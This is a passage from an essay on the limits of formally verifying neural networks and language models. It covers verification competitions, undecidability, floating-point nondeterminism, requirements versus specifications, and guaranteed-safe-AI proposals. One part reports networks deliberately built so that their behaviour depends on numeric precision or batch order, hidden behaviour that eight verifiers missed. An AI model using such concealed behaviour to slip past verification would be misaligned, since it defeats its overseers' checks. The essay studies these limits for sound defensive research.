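| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Classify encoded sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16 | Classify photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
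| TinyImageNet | Classify small images | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | Recognize road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | Classify small images | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how difficult a network is to verify. The tool proved every property of VGG16, the largest network, but left open more than a third of the questions about the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the operations the network performs and on the size of D. In some of the VGG16 instances, only a single pixel may vary.

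The 94% depends on which questions the people who propose benchmarks choose, so it is not a general success rate. For CIFAR-100, they removed questions that a simple method could already prove. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be provably robust, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about these classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it settled 95% of them. Kaulen then picked 60 questions, deliberately including many hard ones, and the tool settled 63% of those in the competition.

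Settling a question may also reveal a weakness in the network. One of Kaulen's networks classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly, but the tool could certify a correct and robust answer for only 66%. For a network trained on a harder set of images, the figures were 41% and 28%.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. However, the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all the instances for which an ordinary search finds a counterexample, so this benchmark would rarely expose a false claim of proof. ACT lost points for ten answers on other benchmarks. The winner lost points once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

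Among these benchmarks, safeNLP is the closest to everyday language. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The set D is a box that contains the encodings of a sentence and its automatically generated paraphrases. All 1,080 answers apply only to the small classifier, not to the much larger model that encodes the sentences.

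### Transformers and language models

Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens. Parts called attention heads calculate how much weight to give each token by multiplying quantities that all depend on the input, and other parts of the network divide by such quantities. In the worked example, splitting on a unit left two simple linear cases, but splitting does not remove these products and quotients. A verifier therefore has to approximate them, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

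Memory is another obstacle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports that standard tools have to hold all the weights and bound coefficients on a single graphics processor, and adapts techniques from large-scale training to split this data across several. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, divide the network instead. Their method proves that the output of the first part stays within some set, then uses that set as the D for the next part. On seven networks and 140 properties, it settled nearly seven times as many problems as existing tools. The idea is the same as Abadi and Lamport's assumptions and guarantees, but here the verifier has the advantage of being able to prove each assumption, because the "environment"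 of each part is another part of the same network.

Several recent projects have extended such proofs to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest current models. Most of these projects come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that other researchers had identified as detecting repeated words. They took 60 sentences in which a name occurs twice and asked whether each head would keep giving the most weight to the same token if every number encoding the sentence could vary by up to 0.0005. They proved that one head would do so in all 60 sentences, but could prove it for the other head in only one sentence.

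These neighbourhoods are extremely small. By the researchers' calibration, a variation of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest encoding in which one token has been swapped for another. The original text is therefore the only input a user can type among the infinitely many points the theorem covers in a neighbourhood of that size.

Zhang and colleagues also certified results across several layers and for the model's final output. For these results, they estimated one of the error terms by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, so the results are strong evidence but not strictly proofs. With a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they certified 41% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per input. An intensive search found no counterexample in 91% of cases, so many of the uncertified cases may well be true.

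In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) checked the simplified stand-ins that researchers use to interpret a language model's layers. They chose a set D that contains real alternative sentences, formed by replacing words with synonyms. Because verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model, they treated each layer of GPT-2 separately and built its input set from sampled sentences instead of carrying the original set through the earlier layers. They proved limits on how far each stand-in can depart from the layer it represents, but the limits became worse in later layers. Replacing a single word with a synonym also changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. In those cases, the claim that GPT-2 is robust to synonyms is false, so even a better verifier could not prove it.

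Another approach is to build a model that is easier to verify. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, began with a transformer of about 8,000 parameters and two tasks, closing a quotation with the right kind of mark and closing a bracket with the right kind of bracket. Somani extracted a small circuit for each task, meaning a few of the network's parts and the connections between them. A solver then proved four things about each circuit:

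- It agrees with a simple reference program on all 128 possible inputs.
- Changes that are irrelevant to the task never affect its choice.
- Removing any one connection would change the choice on at least one input.
- Its choice survives any sufficiently small change to the numbers just before the output.

Running the network on all 128 inputs is enough to establish that it agrees with the reference program. The last property covers infinitely many points, so it needs a proof.

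Somani tried and failed to find such a circuit in the trained model at the size of GPT-2. He then trained a variant with simpler operations, removed the parts that perform division, and replaced some attention heads with short programs. A circuit with three connections passed all four checks on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. Somani stresses that these proofs apply only to the rebuilt model and the listed prompts, and he reports a counterexample from outside the list. The bracket task needs the same method with different symbols, but the only exact circuit for it kept all 144 attention heads.

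Some researchers settle for a proof about average performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method of compact proofs, which turns an explanation of how a network works into a program that reads the weights and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation gives a higher guarantee for less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this method on very small transformers, with one layer of attention, that pick the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every list gives its exact accuracy, but this soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer. If each entry can take 64 values, there are about 17 million lists of four entries and about 10^36 lists of twenty.

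The main obstacle was what the paper calls "compounding structureless errors". Where the explanation doesn't cover some of the weights, the proof has to assume their worst possible effect. These effects may largely cancel out in the actual network, but they add up in the proof, and they would add up over more steps in a deeper network.

### Limits that no tool can remove

Katz and colleagues also showed in 2017 that verifying networks of the kind in the worked example is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Here a solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for them all. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

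This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The goal of the puzzle is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every statement in a list is true. Each statement has a form like "a or b or not c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. For the statement "a or b or not c", it has the unit max(0, c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit equals 1 if the statement is false and 0 if it is true. To penalize values in between, the network also includes the term x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. The sum of all these units and terms is y.

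Then y is never negative, and it equals 0 exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle. Proving that y > 0 for every input in D therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier that always worked would solve 3-SAT quickly, even though this network has only one hidden layer.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP that encodes 100 random puzzles of this kind in a similar way, with up to 100 variables each, and the 2026 winner settled all of them. NP-completeness still gives a reason to expect that every verifier, however good it becomes, will do badly on some networks.

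All of this concerns a single pass through a network, but a language model makes many passes, and an agent makes more. If the length of the text and any other memory are limited, the number of possible situations is finite, so a computer could go through them all in principle, though not in practice. GPT-2, for example, accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10^4814 full-length inputs.

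If memory is unlimited, there is no general method for answering some questions. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computer program. It has a fixed table of rules and an endless tape. At each step it reads one symbol from the tape, and the table determines which symbol to write, which way to move and which part of the table to use next. The table is finite, so a network with fixed weights can contain it. The software around an agent can supply the tape by storing text in files, showing the network one symbol at a time and recording its output. A model without tools could use its own generated text as the tape if it could read back over an unlimited amount of it.

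Suppose a checker could always determine whether an agent will ever delete a file. Someone could then take any program, have the agent simulate it and delete a file if the program finishes, and use the checker to find out whether the program ever finishes. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the method predicts that it will finish and stopping otherwise. The checker therefore cannot exist. A single network is enough for this argument, because one of Turing's machines can run any program written on its tape. Even if that network's weights were public and permanent, no method would give the right answer for every input.

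This result has limits. Real computers have limited storage, and whether an agent will delete a file within its next 100 steps is a finite question. The lack of a general method also doesn't prevent proofs in particular cases. In 1949, as Albarghouthi recounts, Turing himself published a proof that a program for computing factorials always finishes with the right answer. If the software around an agent rejects every command to delete a file, a programmer can prove that the agent will never delete one by such a command, without analysing the network.

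Step 2 still holds. A claim about f depends only on the file of weights and the description of the architecture, so it is closed in the validation sense. But being closed removes only one obstacle to verification, missing information. A fully determined question can still take too long to settle, as with the best move in a chess position, and most interesting questions about a large language model are like that today. If nobody can prove that a model will never output a certain sentence, even when the set of possible prompts is completely defined, the openness of the deployed system is not the reason, so the failure is not evidence for step 4. Better verifiers may reduce such failures, but they would not supply the missing facts about users, files and other programs on which step 4 depends.

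## From the mathematical function to the running computation

A theorem about f(x; θ) applies to a formula, but producing an output requires running that formula on a computer, which rounds numbers, depends on software that may contain mistakes, and occasionally breaks down. A deployed network may therefore be open in the validation sense even before it receives any user input. The same is true of every computer program, and people were debating this decades before anyone deployed a language model.

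### Fetzer's attack on program verification

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming an exact science because, in principle, one can deduce every consequence of running a program from its text. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this view in *Program verification* (1988), which Oreskes and colleagues cite in their critique of model validation.

Fetzer distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, such as a rule for sorting a list, and people can prove things about it, as they can about numbers. A program, as Fetzer used the word, is part of a physical machine and causes things to happen in it. What a machine will do is an empirical question, and observation never provides the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". If that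 is right, the closed-system exception covers the function f but not any computer that evaluates it.

The article drew many angry letters. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute and found that people on both sides were confusing a mathematical model with the thing it represents. A proof of a program's correctness is about a model of a computer. It applies to an actual computer only as far as the model fits, and there is usually no way to prove that it fits. Barwise agreed with Fetzer on this point, but noted that it holds for all applied mathematics, including calculations of orbits and areas. He thought models of computers were better than most, because people built the machines and understand them reasonably well, and he worried far more about models of the people who use the machines.

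The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter that Barwise had misquoted Hoare. Hoare wrote about the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment", and Barwise had left out that phrase. Barwise replied that the phrase doesn't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings in which a program runs or a mathematical description of them. On the second reading, Hoare's claim is defensible but depends on how well the description fits.

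Another critic answered Fetzer with a deliberately trivial counterexample, in which the specification allows a machine to do anything. Every machine meets this specification, however badly built, and we can prove this without observations. This refutes the claim that we can prove nothing about a physical object, but only with an empty specification. If a specification rules anything out, a broken machine can violate it.

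The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson has less patience with Fetzer's argument. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, he points out that physicists have proved theorems about models of planets and black holes since Newton, and that such theorems helped people land on the Moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. He prefers his colleague Avra Cohn's critique, published a year after Fetzer's, which objected to specific claims that exaggerated what researchers had verified.

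Testing is also limited, because software that passes its tests can still fail under conditions that weren't tested. A driver who takes a car out for an hour can guess how it will handle a steep hill, but a tester can't extrapolate that way with software. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

Fetzer was right that no proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do, but that doesn't mean the remaining doubt is large. For judging how large it is, the track record of verified software is better evidence than the definition of a program.

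### The record of verified software

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps other programs apart). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, a colleague who knows the project, what the developers of the seL4 kernel still test. They test the parts of the kernel that the proofs take as assumptions, and configurations that nobody has verified. They also test how fast the kernel runs and how it works with other software, and they check the specification by testing whether the kernel's commands do what the designers intended. Researchers who searched for bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates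 source code into machine instructions), found some in its unverified parts. Paulson concludes that people do not seem to discover bugs in verified code. This is impressive, but experts built both programs with unusual care, so some of the credit may belong to them rather than to the proofs.

Verifying one small kernel took 20 person-years, which made verification impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that this has changed. Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Anthropic's language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

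EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of the libraries' existing fuzz tests exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzz tests are small programs that usually check only a sample of inputs, by feeding a library large numbers of automatically generated ones to see whether it crashes. The proofs took a few weeks.

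These theorems assume that each program runs as a single sequence of instructions on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as the theorems' model of the machine describes. The proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. For example, a library that decodes images could pass every check and still produce the wrong picture.

A language model can easily write an invalid proof, but Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that this does little harm because a separate proof checker, a small program that people have verified, rejects any invalid step. In 1979, as Barwise recounts, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that proofs about programs are less trustworthy than proofs in mathematics because they are too long and boring for anyone to read. Proof checkers address much of this objection because they can check all of these proofs.

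Other researchers are reducing the number of things a proof has to assume. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while executing one compiled program on an x86 processor. These processors are harder to model than RISC-V processors but much more common. The proof is about the machine instructions, not the source code, so it doesn't have to assume that the compiler is correct.

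None of these programs is a neural network, but every neural network runs on ordinary software. Someone might therefore prove that this software computes f correctly, if f has an exact definition. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, show that the usual definition is looser than it appears. Verifiers normally analyze a translation of the network into ONNX, a standard file format that has no formally defined meaning. The ONNX documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence, and refers readers to other software for details of several operations. A working group has begun work on a stricter version for safety-related systems. Cordeiro and colleagues would like researchers either to verify the program that runs or to prove that guarantees about the idealized network also hold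 for it.

### Why the same weights can give different outputs

Even a program without bugs does not compute f exactly. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that gives the size. The common "double precision" format has 53 significant binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to 2^53 (about nine quadrillion), but just beyond that it can store only every second one.

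On a computer, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 on a computer that rounds down. Double precision cannot represent 2^53 + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2^53, and subtracting 2^53 leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision. In single precision, which has 24 significant binary digits, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, whereas in double precision it gives 1.

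Smaller numbers show the same effect. The exact sum of 100 and ten copies of 0.4 is 104. A computer that keeps three significant digits and rounds to the nearest number it can store gets 104 if it adds the small numbers first, because they add up to 4 before it adds 100. If it starts with 100, the first addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. The same thing happens in the other nine additions, so the result is 100.

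A network adds up thousands of products in every layer. Graphics processors do this quickly by splitting each sum into parts, computing the parts simultaneously and then combining them. The order of the additions depends on how the sum is split, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the size of the job.

The rounding errors in one user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service at the same time. Companies that serve a language model to many users seldom process one request at a time, because that would leave most of the processor idle. Their software collects requests that arrive at about the same moment and runs them through the network as a batch. In the formula for f, the requests in a batch have no effect on one another. But the library may split its sums differently for a batch of three than for a batch of thirty, which can change the rounding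 errors in each result.

These differences are usually tiny, but a language model can magnify them. If two tokens have almost the same score and the software always picks the higher one, a change in the last digit of a score can change which token it picks. Every later pass through the network then has a different input, and the two replies may have little in common from that point on. Someone who sends the same prompt to the same model twice can therefore get different replies even with random sampling turned off. In an agent, the changed token could be part of a command.

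The claim "this prompt produces this reply" is open in the validation sense because the reply also depends on the service's other traffic, which the user cannot see.

### Proofs that fail on the running network

Rounding also affects proofs. Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it reports as proved is true of the exact function f. It is practically sound if every such property is also true of the network as it runs, for every output the hardware and software could produce. If the order of additions varies, one input can have several outputs, and a practically sound verifier must cover them all.

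Verifier developers have long guarded against rounding in their own calculations, but this achieves only theoretical soundness. In the three-digit example, a verifier that adds the small numbers first gets a total of exactly 104, with no rounding at any step, and can correctly report that the exact total is at least 102. A deployed computer that starts with 100 will still output 100. Making the verifier more precise would not help, because its answer is already exact and the deployed computer is doing a different calculation.

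Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen with interval bounds and with the more refined bounds that verifiers use. If the environment allows every order of addition, then for some inputs there is an order in which a verifier's bounds miss an output that the deployed network could produce. A verifier could avoid the problem by finding the order that gives the most extreme result, but the researchers suspect that this is NP-hard, and they showed that sorting the numbers by size doesn't always work.

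To see how much could go wrong, researchers altered a network that recognizes handwritten digits so that its behaviour would depend on where it ran. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was accurate in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit. Each network had the same weights and classified the same images in both settings.

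A third network responded to the order of additions, and its results show directly that batching can change accuracy. On a graphics processor running the widely used library PyTorch, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. On an ordinary processor with a different library, Flux, the pattern was reversed.

The researchers then tried eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. Among them was β-CROWN, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the last two verification competitions. Every verifier missed the hidden behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest version of the behaviour that depended on order, although that version did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. All the verifiers detected the easiest version. Four of them also detected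 an intermediate version, which Szász and colleagues attributed to luck.

An attacker deliberately built these networks, and an ordinary network would not lose nearly all its accuracy because of a change in batch size. But the experiment shows that a proof about f does not limit how far the running network can depart from f. This matters most to people who verify a network from someone they don't trust.

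Smaller disagreements arise without any attacker. While scoring the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples were valid on one machine but not on another. When the organizers reran these counterexamples on their own hardware, the rounding differed and the violations disappeared. They had not noticed this in earlier years.

The organizers therefore scored the contest twice, once accepting only actual violations and once also accepting inputs that came within a millionth of a violation. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the participants that the change only swapped fifth and sixth place. In the main track, however, the number of answers counted as wrong rose from 62 under the strict rule to 495 under the lenient one, mostly because of one tool, SobolBox. The winner had no wrong answers under either rule. The strict rule may unfairly reject a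 violation that did occur on the tool's own machine, and the lenient rule may unfairly penalize a correct proof, because coming within a millionth of a violation is not a violation.

### How much engineers can repair

Engineers can remove much of this openness by fixing the order of the additions. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds hold for a deployed network if it always adds in one known order and the verifier computes the bounds in that same order, with the same precision and rounding rules. In the three-digit example, a verifier that starts with 100 and rounds its bounds outward gets a range of 100 to 101 after the first addition, 100 to 102 after the second, and 100 to 110 after the tenth. The final range contains both the exact total of 104 and the computer's 100.

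This makes the bounds looser, so the verifier will settle fewer questions. Libraries vary the order of operations because different orders are faster for different batch sizes, so a service that uses a single order for every batch gives up some speed. The verifier also has to reproduce every relevant detail of the deployed system, and a company that buys new processors or updates a library may have to repeat its proofs.

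Another remedy is to avoid floating-point numbers. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available. Engineers can convert a network to fixed-point arithmetic, which in effect uses whole numbers of some small unit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness because its rounding errors are bounded. The converted network computes a slightly different function, so the proof has to be about that function.

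A verifier can also allow for rounding error without knowing the order of the additions. By a standard result in numerical analysis, if a computer adds n numbers in any order and rounds to the nearest number each time, the error is at most (n − 1) × u × S, where u is the largest relative error in one rounding and S is the sum of the numbers' sizes, ignoring minus signs. In the three-digit example, n is 11, u is 0.005 and S is 104, so the error is at most 5.2; the actual error was 4. To guarantee that the computer's total is at least 90, a verifier would have to prove that the exact total is at least 95.2, which is true. In a network with many layers, these margins accumulate and may become too wide to be useful, but the verifier would then return "unknown" rather than a false proof.

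Chips have defects, and stray radiation occasionally changes a stored number. Engineers can make such failures rarer with error-correcting memory and repeated calculations, but they cannot eliminate them, and no theorem rules them out. Fetzer is right about this. But the calculator discussed in earlier sections can fail in the same ways, and people reasonably ignore that possibility.

The openness of the computation therefore only weakly supports step 4. Engineers can find out the order in which a processor adds numbers and change it, whereas a hydrologist cannot find out how every grain in an aquifer is packed. Companies that choose not to control the order do so mostly for speed.

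For large language models, the effect on proofs hardly matters yet, because nobody can verify f at that size. It matters more for testing. A tester who gets a harmless reply to a prompt cannot assume that the next user who types the same prompt will get the same reply. Fixing the order of the additions, along with any deliberate randomness, would make that assumption safe. It would not improve the replies, and a model that gave a dangerous reply to some prompt would give it every time.

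## From proved outputs to results in the world

Suppose engineers fix the order of every addition so that a network always gives the same reply to the same prompt, and someone proves a property of all its replies. According to step 3 of the argument, people need to predict what the deployed system will bring about, which this proof does not establish. One might object that developers are responsible only for their network's outputs, as the publisher of a road atlas is responsible for the maps and not for where people drive.

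The objection is right for some claims. If a school wants a chatbot that never prints a certain swear word, a proof about its outputs is enough. But someone who lets an AI system answer their email usually cares about who finds out what, which is a fact about people rather than text. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, also distinguishes specifications of outputs from specifications of outcomes. A rule against harmful advice is about outcomes, because the harm depends on what happens to the people who follow the advice.

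### Requirements, specifications and the world

In the 1990s the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how claims about outputs and outcomes fit together. They distinguished three kinds of statement:

- The requirement, R, describes what people want to be true in the world.
- The specification, S, describes what the machine does at its boundary with the world, in terms of the signals it receives and sends.
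- The domain assumptions, W, describe how the world behaves regardless of the machine.

A design is adequate if W and S together entail R (W, S ⊢ R). Anyone can check the entailment by logic alone, and a programmer may be able to prove that a program meets S. But W is empirical, so people can only confirm it, in Oreskes and colleagues' sense of the word.

If R is only about outputs, as in the swear word example, S can repeat R and W can be empty. In every other case, a proof about a network's weights establishes at most S.

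Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, gave the example of the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which in 1960 reported a massive missile attack when its radar had picked up the rising moon. R was that the alarm should sound only if missiles were coming. S was, roughly, that it should sound if the radar received echoes of a certain kind. The program may have met S perfectly, but to get from S to R the designers needed the assumption that only missiles return such echoes, which was false.

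R can also be wrong if it fails to express what people want. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "validation" for this wider check of both the specification and the finished system, which is meant to answer the question "did I build the right system?"

### Two rules for an email assistant

Consider a language model that reads a company's email and sends replies. The company gives it two rules: never send a message to an address outside the company, and never disclose confidential information.

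The first rule is about strings of characters. Before the software sends a message, a filter can compare the part of each recipient's address after the @ sign with the company's own domain, and block the message if any of them differs. A programmer can prove that the filter does this for every possible output of the network, without looking at the weights. A filter that searched for the company's domain anywhere in the address would let through an outsider who had put it before the @ sign, but trying to prove the filter correct would expose such mistakes.

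The obvious filter for the second rule blocks any message containing a phrase from a list of confidential names and figures. The table lists the conditions in the world that each filter depends on.

| | Outside addresses | Confidential information |
|---|---|---|
| R | The assistant's messages arrive only in the mailboxes of people who work for the company | Nobody learns a confidential fact from the assistant's messages without being entitled to it |
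| S | The software sends a message only if every recipient's address is in the company's domain | The software sends a message only if it contains no phrase on the list |
| W | The mail server delivers only to the addresses given; the assistant has no other way to send messages; every address in the domain belongs only to current staff; no mailbox forwards its mail outside | The list is complete; nobody who lacks the right to a confidential fact can work it out from a message that contains no phrase on the list |

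In the first column, R follows from S and W. Suppose one of the assistant's messages arrived in an outsider's mailbox. By W, either the message was addressed to the outsider or a mailbox it was addressed to forwarded it. By S, every address on the message was in the company's domain. By W, all those addresses belong to staff and none of them forwards mail outside, so the message cannot have reached an outsider.

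These assumptions can fail. A project mailing list with an address in the company's domain may include a client, and an employee may have set up forwarding to a private account. But an administrator can check the mailing lists and forwarding rules in an afternoon, before anything goes wrong. The check needs repeating because the world may change while the software stays the same, as with Lehman's E-type programs. The claim is open in the validation sense, much as a claim about a calculator's display is.

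The second column is different. Suppose the company is secretly negotiating to buy a firm in Leeds, and the assistant replies to a meeting request by writing that the finance director will be in Leeds on Tuesday. The sentence contains no confidential phrase. Most recipients would learn nothing about the deal from it, but one who had heard that the firm was for sale might guess that the company was trying to buy it. Once the company has announced the purchase, the same sentence no longer reveals a secret.

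Neither a longer list nor a more sophisticated filter would solve this. Suppose a test T took the assistant's input x and output y and returned "disclosure" exactly when a disclosure had occurred. Now consider two situations with the same x and y, where the recipient had already heard about the sale in only one. Only the other situation involves a disclosure, but T must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding the recipient's job and past messages to x would distinguish some such situations, but the same argument applies to any two with identical records in which the recipient knows different things.

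This rules out an exact test, but a cautious one is still possible. For example, the company could allow only twelve approved sentences. Even then, the choice of sentence can convey up to 3.6 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An assistant that sends nothing meets R while relying on almost nothing in W, but nobody would want it. For each additional kind of message the company allows, W must include more about what recipients know and can infer.

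The last assumption in the second column also nearly restates R. Nobody can check it independently of the result, except by waiting for a leak. So the revised step 4 holds for this rule.

### How well a model can fit

Smith concluded from cases like the false alarm that a program is only ever correct relative to a model. He argued that programmers always form a model of the problem first and then write the program in terms of it. A proof of correctness relates the program to that model, but every model leaves things out, and Smith wrote that "we have no theory" of how the model relates to the world. He therefore thought that people should not feel safer because someone had proved their missile-warning software correct.

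In *Limiting Program Verification*, a 1996 reply, Ladkin agrees that a correct program may fail to do what people intend, and remarks that almost everyone in software engineering accepts this. He disputes the idea that models are always loose imitations. Some are, such as a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel, which is a separate object that shares only some of the real aircraft's properties. Smith's example of a hospital system that controls the release of drugs into a patient's blood needs a similar imitation of the patient, which may match the patient poorly. But someone who counts five oranges in a bowl is picking out a feature the bowl really has, not building an imitation of it, and arithmetic then gives them exact truths about the oranges.

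The email rules fall on opposite sides of Ladkin's line. The domain in an address is like the number of oranges, because the filter can read it in the message. Any test for disclosure must rely on an imitation of what is in the recipient's mind, and that is at least as hard to get right as imitating a patient's response to a drug.

Ladkin also denies that human involvement makes a specification less rigorous. The designer can write a conditional specification, which states how the system will behave if the operators do what their own specification requires. Researchers have formalized parts of the flight crew's manual for the Airbus A320 in this way. Ladkin grants that it may be harder to ensure that the crew follow the manual, but says this has nothing to do with logical rigour. That is correct, but step 4 depends on whether the condition is true. Airlines train pilots to follow the manual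 and examine them on it, whereas nobody trains the recipients of a company's email not to draw conclusions.

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the Turing Award for work on model checking, draws a similar distinction in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). He calls a system "technical" if a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs defines which outputs are correct. Chess programs and autopilots are technical. In a "non-technical" system, inputs or outputs are sensory or linguistic, so someone has to interpret them before judging whether an output is correct. Language models are the main example. No formal rule leads from the question "What is the capital of France?" to the answer "Paris", although Sifakis accepts that people can check such factual answers unambiguously. But he thinks that test results for fairness or freedom from bias have no objective value.

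Sifakis's distinction between technical and non-technical works better for claims than for systems. The email assistant is non-technical by that definition, but the rule about addresses is a mathematical property of its outputs. An autopilot is technical, but whether it gave the passengers a comfortable flight depends on interpretation. Disclosure is also harder to check than the capital of France, because a table of countries and capitals would reduce the question about France to comparing strings, and no table of sentences could do that for disclosure.

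Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue more generally that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" is bound to be incomplete. The paper is a brief summary of continuing work, so it carries less weight than a full proof, but its conclusion agrees with the argument about the two situations. Young responds by looking for physical limits on a system that hold whatever its software does.

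### Environments with unknown variables

W is even harder to establish when engineers cannot list everything it should include. A program that controls a printer exchanges a known set of signals with it, and the printer can affect the program only through those signals. A self-driving car has no such known set of interactions with its surroundings, and its sensors detect only part of those surroundings, with errors. Engineers do not know in advance how many cars and pedestrians will be nearby or what they will do, and nobody may have thought of some of the variables that matter.

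Module checking, which allows for every possible behaviour of the environment, works well for printers and sandwich machines but proves too little about a car on the road. If other drivers may do anything, a collision is always possible, so verification can only find the car unsafe. Engineers therefore have to exclude some behaviour by making assumptions about drivers.

They can also work backwards from the property they want. An algorithm computes the weakest assumption about the surroundings that would guarantee the property, and the car checks while driving whether the assumption still holds. Researchers have shown that this is feasible in simple cases. But the car can check only assumptions about things its sensors measure.

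Assuming that the email assistant's recipient may know anything is like assuming that a driver may do anything. Any sentence could give that recipient the last clue they need, so the assistant would pass verification only if it never wrote anything.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using three components to give advanced AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The second is a safety specification, which defines what must not happen, or may happen only with a small probability. The third is a verifier, which checks that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model is W and the safety specification is a kind of R.

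This scheme requires no proof about the AI's weights. Nora Ammann, who defended the proposal in early 2025 in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees with Zac Hatfield-Dodds that nobody can reason formally about the weights of large models. Steve Omohundro proposes that the AI supply a proof with each solution, and that a "gatekeeper" program between the AI and the world let a solution through only if its proof is valid. This avoids having to analyse a large network, but nearly everything then depends on W.

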